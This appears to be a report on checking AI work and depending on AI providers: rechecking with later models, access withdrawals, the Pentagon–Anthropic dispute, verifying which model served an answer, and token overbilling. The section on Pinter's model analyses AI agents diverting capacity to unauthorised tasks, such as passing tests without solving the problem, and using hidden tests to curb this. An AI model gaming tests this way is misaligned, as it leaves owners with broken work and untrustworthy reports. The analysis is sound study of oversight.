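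### Checking again when models catch up

Better models keep coming out, so cheap models stay behind the most capable ones. On any given task, though, the gap often closes within months, and a firm can then use a cheap model to check old work. Suppose the firm has its best model summarise 100 purchase agreements in December, and eight of the summaries each contain an error that will cost $20,000 if nobody finds it. By the following summer, a cheap open-weight model may be as capable as the model that wrote the summaries. If it reviews them for $1 each and finds half the errors, the firm spends $100, plus its lawyers' time on corrections and false alarms, to avoid $80,000 in losses.

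Checking the output again with a later model works only if the check happens before the loss. An overlooked termination clause may do no harm for five years, but a client who relied on a bad summary to decide whether to buy a company can't take the decision back. The later model may also repeat some of the earlier one's mistakes, as capable models tend to do.

When work comes with a certificate, checking it does not depend on cheap models improving. The small program that checks Lean proofs could not have found the lattice results, but it can check them. The law firm can get part of the same benefit by requiring its best model to attach the exact words of the contract to every statement in a summary. Software can then match the quotations to the contract, so a lawyer or a cheaper model has to judge only whether each passage supports its statement and whether the summary left anything out.

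Software can confirm almost nothing in advice on whether the client should sign, and the client may need that advice within days. The best available check may then be a second frontier model, which is no weaker than the first but costs about as much to run. Only a few companies sell frontier models.

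## Reliance on a single provider

The law firm may already depend on one of these companies for all its AI models, including the one that reviews its summaries. Some people who think cheap AI makes checking more important see this reliance as a danger that low prices do not remove. A firm with one provider has no independent second answer to compare with the first. It is exposed to the same model faults as every other customer, and the provider can change or withdraw the model without the firm's consent.

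Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the value of the missing second answer. Shared mistakes can also weaken checks that the firm gets for free. If a bank lends a client part of the price of a company, the bank's lawyers will read the same contracts as the firm. Suppose they used to catch half the errors that the firm missed, in time to prevent any loss. A missed error that would otherwise cost $2,000 then cost $1,000 on average. If the bank's lawyers start using the same model and overlook the same clauses, the average returns to $2,000. The error rate at which the firm's own $40 check pays for itself falls from 5% to 2.5%, so the firm should check more.

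### Changes and withdrawals

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the most serious loss of access so far. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July. Businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Most had no claim under their contracts, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order.

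The model came back with tighter guardrails, so customers could not assume it would behave as it had in their tests. A firm that had tested it on 50 contracts in May would have had reason to repeat the test in July.

Woodward and Rogoyski are mainly concerned with countries. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and they call all other countries "dependent states". They compare these countries' position with reliance on GPS. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems because the United States could deny them its GPS signal in a crisis. Most countries can't afford to do the same with frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on hardware they control, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool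 resources with their neighbours.

One withdrawal of less than three weeks is little evidence of how often this will happen. Woodward and Rogoyski call the danger to national security prospective, since most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic failings. But they expect other companies to face similar orders, and they cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the US government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

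### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government customers can also worry about depending on a provider. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, the president and the defence secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

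The government argues that it can't rely on a supplier that keeps its own limits on what its model will do. At a hearing in May, two of three appeal judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were reason enough to label the company a supply chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the model's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The judges were also reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United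 States Department of War*.

Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its views and misused a national security law. In the dissenting judge's view, a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover. In a separate case in California, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in August. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). According to ABC News, she also found that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

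The two rulings concern parallel designations, and both were in effect after the September decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

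Whichever side is right about the law, a department that builds its systems around one company's model must accept that company's limits or find a replacement. A contractor that uses only that model can lose access to it because of a dispute it isn't involved in. A second supplier would help both of them, but checking the model's answers more carefully would not.

### How many buyers use several providers

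There is little public evidence on how many customers rely on a single provider. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied usage from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where one account gives access to many companies' models. The two popular coding apps and two popular chat apps that Fradkin examined closely each used a mix of models. In both coding apps, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro second. OpenRouter now reports more than eight million developers and over 400 models, according to *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

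These figures probably overstate how widely customers spread their work. People who join a marketplace of models are the most likely to want several, and Fradkin's data leave out AI companies' own products, such as ChatGPT. An app can also use five models while each of its users sticks to one. Even a person who uses Claude to write code and Gemini to translate is not comparing their answers to the same question.

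Other results suggest that many customers are loyal. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of other companies' models did not visibly change. Sonnet kept its customers even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less ($1.25 per million tokens, compared with $3) and scored higher on a coding benchmark (72.9%, compared with 60.4%). Fradkin suggests that Sonnet may have strengths that benchmarks don't measure, or that customers may stay because of the brand or because their tools work well with Sonnet.

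### What a second provider costs

Falling prices make a second provider much easier to afford. If the firm produces a summary with Claude Fable 5.2 for $26.54 and has Muse Ember 1.1 review it for 8 cents, the review adds 0.3% to the bill. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) rejects sending every request to two providers because it at least doubles the cost, which is a serious objection when a summary costs $5 but not when it costs five cents.

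Most of the cost of a backup model is the work of vetting it. If checking each of 50 test contracts takes $40 of a lawyer's time, vetting costs $2,000. If the firm had no backup and its only provider withdrew the model, writing 1,000 contract summaries by hand at $300 each would cost $300,000. Vetting a backup is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a withdrawal during the work is above about 0.7%, a threshold that lower token prices hardly change.

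What the firm gets for its money depends on what the second source has in common with the first.

| Second source | A different view of the contract? | Protection if the first company fails? | Protection from a government order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same company | A little | No | No |
| The same open-weight model from another host | No | Yes | Only if the order does not cover the new host |
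| A model from another company in the same country | Partly | Yes | Only if the order names one company |
| A different open-weight model on the firm's own hardware | Partly | Yes | Yes, for the copy it already has |

The last option comes closest to independence, because nobody can switch off a copy the firm has downloaded. But the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict future ones. The firm would keep its copy, but the copy would fall further behind newer models each year.

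### Whether competition can replace checking

If customers can switch easily, a provider that does bad work should lose them, and that threat might keep it honest without much checking. However, customers can only punish faults that someone notices. Reputation helps when customers return often, though Iyidogan and Ozkes found that reputation works only if the price includes a large enough markup.

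Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines a different kind of market pressure, which acts on the AI agents themselves. In Pinter's model, each firm owns some AI capacity and leaves an agent to divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the problem. The agent maximises

expected share of profit that survives × profit + score from the unauthorised task

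Each additional unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score. Diverting capacity also raises the probability of a common loss, a disaster that destroys part of every firm's output, so only a share of profit is expected to survive.

Falling wages limit how much capacity the agents divert. If agents everywhere divert capacity, less AI is available for useful work, and firms want fewer workers to work alongside it. Wages then fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable and gives agents a reason to return to it. If the agents care little enough about the score, they may divert nothing even though nobody checks them.

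The common loss works in the opposite direction, because it reduces profits but not the agent's score. When other agents divert a lot, profits will probably be lost, so each agent has less reason to work for them. In one illustration, the same economy can settle with agents diverting either 3% or 87% of capacity. The probability of a common loss is about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. Pinter chose the values to show that both outcomes are possible, not as forecasts.

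One extension lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't work. More verification reduces diversion, but owners may buy too much or too little of it. Each owner expects wages to stay the same, but when all of them verify more, useful output grows, firms compete for the same workers and wages rise, so each owner gains less than expected. Without the risk of a common loss, society would be better off if they all verified slightly less. When there is such a risk, verification also protects other firms, a benefit that its buyer ignores, and this effect can be larger or smaller than the wage effect.

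Pinter reaches a firmer conclusion about how owners divide their spending between AI capacity and verification. People are better off if owners make a small, coordinated shift from capacity to verification, compared with the split owners would choose for themselves. Better control makes up for the lost capacity, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of a common loss fall. Cheaper AI would presumably lead firms to install more capacity, which in the basic model, with the risk held fixed, increases both useful work and diversion.

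The model can't show whether competition among AI providers makes checking unnecessary, because it covers competition between firms hiring workers. Pinter leaves the choice between providers to future work. Another extension puts the agents of many firms under one controller, which could be a shared provider. Shared control can increase diversion, because the controller benefits from lower wages across its clients, or reduce it, because the controller also bears more of the common loss.

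Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values to get a sense of scale. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity and that a common loss has a probability of 0.1% to 1.3%. These figures are guesses, and the low diversion comes mostly from the models' assumptions. Two of the models' 36 scenarios gave loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

### Confirming which model ran

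A firm that pays for a second provider's model also has to know that it is getting that model, which is the purpose of serving verification. *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?* (Kind, 2025) sets out four guarantees that a complete system should give.

| Guarantee | What it means | How a provider could break it at the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The model reads exactly what the customer sent | It drops the last pages of a long contract |
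| Settings | The model runs with the settings the customer chose | It runs at low effort when the firm paid for high |
| Model | The advertised model produces the answer | It uses a cheaper model |
| Output | The customer receives exactly what the model wrote | It edits or shortens the summary |

Kind briefly asserts, without measurements, that Anthropic has silently modified inputs and that OpenAI regularly swaps models without telling users. None of the guarantees ensures that the answer is right.

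The cheapest method compares a service's answers with those of the model it claims to provide. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models trivial questions with one-word answers, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and the answers they give most often differ from model to model. An auditor collects answers from a trusted source and from the service under test, then measures how different the two sets are.

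At the cut-off where both kinds of mistake are equally common, the test with its full set of questions rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. That is good enough for a first screening but not for an accusation, because if 50 of 1,000 services were cheating, the test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 honest ones. The test also excludes reasoning models whose hidden reasoning the auditor can't switch off.

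Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In 10 pairs, the answers differed as much as answers from different models do. An earlier study that Bruckner cites found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models did not match the published weights. Some of these providers may be running the right model at lower numerical precision, which is cheaper and can make the answers worse, so a mismatch does not prove that they substituted another model.

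SVIP, a method Sun and colleagues first published in 2024, requires more from the provider, which must return a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer. The customer checks this record with a small program trained to recognise only the advertised model's activity. Checking a single answer is fairly reliable, and combining 30 answers reduces the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions to less than one in 100,000 each. The method needs the model's weights, so customers can use it for open-weight models but not for Claude or GPT.

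Cryptographic proofs can also work for closed models. The provider first publishes a commitment that fixes which model it will use without revealing the weights. It then produces a proof that this model gave the answer. Customers can check a proof quickly, but making one is slow. Sun and colleagues report that an earlier system of this kind took more than 803 seconds for one request.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by requiring proofs for only a random sample of answers. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for a proof only after the answer arrives. Because computers running the same model can round numbers slightly differently, the proof shows how far the run departed from an ideal run of the sealed model. Small differences are normal, but a substitute model produces many large ones.

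| Method | What the provider must do | Reported accuracy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word fingerprints | Nothing | 7.3% error rate, or 10.6% with about 120 questions | $34.44 for all 165 models |
| SVIP | Return a record of internal activity | Flags under 5% of honest answers and passes under 3% of substituted ones | Under 0.01 seconds per request |
| A proof of every answer | Prove each answer | Very strong guarantee | Over 803 seconds per request |
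| IMMACULATE | Record every run and prove a sample | Catches 42% to 99% of substituted answers and 1.3% to 10.3% of those run at lower precision | Slows the service by up to 1%, and each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the answer |

A low chance of catching any one answer is enough if the auditor tests many. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the audit catches only 1% of the bad answers. The number of audits needed for a 95% chance of catching the provider is

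log(0.05) / log(1 − 10% × 1%) = about 3,000

If the audit catches 42% of bad answers, 70 audits are enough, however many requests the provider serves. The need for output checking does grow with use, because every extra summary may contain its own mistake.

The sampled method still requires some trust. In the prototype, a protected part of the provider's processor certified the computation, so the auditor had to trust the hardware. A customer of a closed model also has to trust that the company sealed the model it advertised. The seal is most useful for showing that a model has not changed. The law firm could use it to check whether its test on 50 contracts still applied. The Pentagon could use it to check whether a supplier had altered a model since delivery, but not whether the original would refuse a task.

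### When substitution pays

If serving the advertised model costs $6 per million tokens and serving a substitute costs $1, a dishonest provider gains $5 per million by cheating. Cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × penalty > total gain from cheating

Suppose a provider that gets caught has to pay $10,000.

| | At first | Both costs fall tenfold | Both costs fall tenfold and volume rises tenfold | Only the substitute gets cheaper |
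|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the advertised model, per million tokens | $6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $6 |
| Cost of the substitute, per million tokens | $1 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Gain per million tokens | $5 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $5.90 |
| Millions of tokens a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Total gain | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,900 |
| Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | 50% | 5% | 50% | 59% |

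The second column of figures supports the claim that cheaper AI needs less verification. When the costs of the advertised model and its substitute both fall and volume stays the same, a 5% chance of detection deters cheating as well as a 50% chance did before. If volume also grows tenfold, the chance of detection needed returns to 50%. If only the substitute gets cheaper, as can happen with frontier models, the provider has more reason to cheat than before costs fell.

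The claim also depends on the penalty staying the same. A fixed fine stays the same when prices fall, but the main penalty for many providers is losing the customer. If profits fall tenfold along with prices, the value of keeping the customer also falls tenfold, so the provider must still face a 50% chance of detection to be deterred. Customers could solve this by writing a fixed penalty into the contract.

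At a given volume, the price fall makes cheating less tempting for a provider, but it does not reduce the firm's loss if the provider cheats anyway. If a summary takes 20,000 tokens, substituting the cheaper model earns the provider 10 cents before the price fall and one cent after it. Suppose the substitute gets 10% of summaries wrong instead of 5%, no lawyer checks them, and each error costs the firm $2,000. Each substituted summary then costs the firm an extra $100 on average.

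### Bills for tokens that customers cannot see

Reasoning models complicate this calculation because providers often charge for the model's working but hide it. A customer who is billed for 100,000 tokens but sees only a two-page summary can't tell whether the model wrote that many. Guo and colleagues consider overbilling a more serious threat than model substitution because it leaves no trace in the answer. The answer still comes from the genuine model, so its fingerprint will match.

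An invented token also costs nothing to produce, so the provider keeps its whole price. At $10 per million tokens, adding 20,000 invented tokens to a bill brings in 20 cents. A tenfold price cut reduces that to two cents, but the provider could restore its gain by inventing ten times as many tokens, without waiting for customers to order more work. Falling prices therefore protect customers less against overbilling than against substitution.

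Guo and colleagues' proofs cover the reported number of tokens as well as the model. They showed mathematically that their method treats overbilling as a form of substitution, but they did not test overbilling separately. Without such proofs, a customer mostly has to trust the bill. Chen and colleagues cite audits that found billing deviations of up to 62.8% at commercial gateways, which pass customers' requests on to other providers.

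A provider that counts tokens correctly can still inflate bills by secretly making the model pad its output. Chen and colleagues developed a test for such padding that doesn't need the provider's help. In experiments on four open-weight models, its average detection rate was 85.1%, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest services. When applied to 15 real services, it flagged 7. At a 2% false-alarm rate, 15 honest services would produce an average of 0.3 flags, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the real services may differ from the models in the experiments, and a flag shows only that a service's behaviour is consistent with padding.

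The law firm could pay a fixed price per summary instead of paying by the token. The provider would then gain nothing by lengthening its answers or overstating its token counts. But it would keep any savings from using a cheaper model or less reasoning, so the firm would have more reason to verify which model and settings the provider used.
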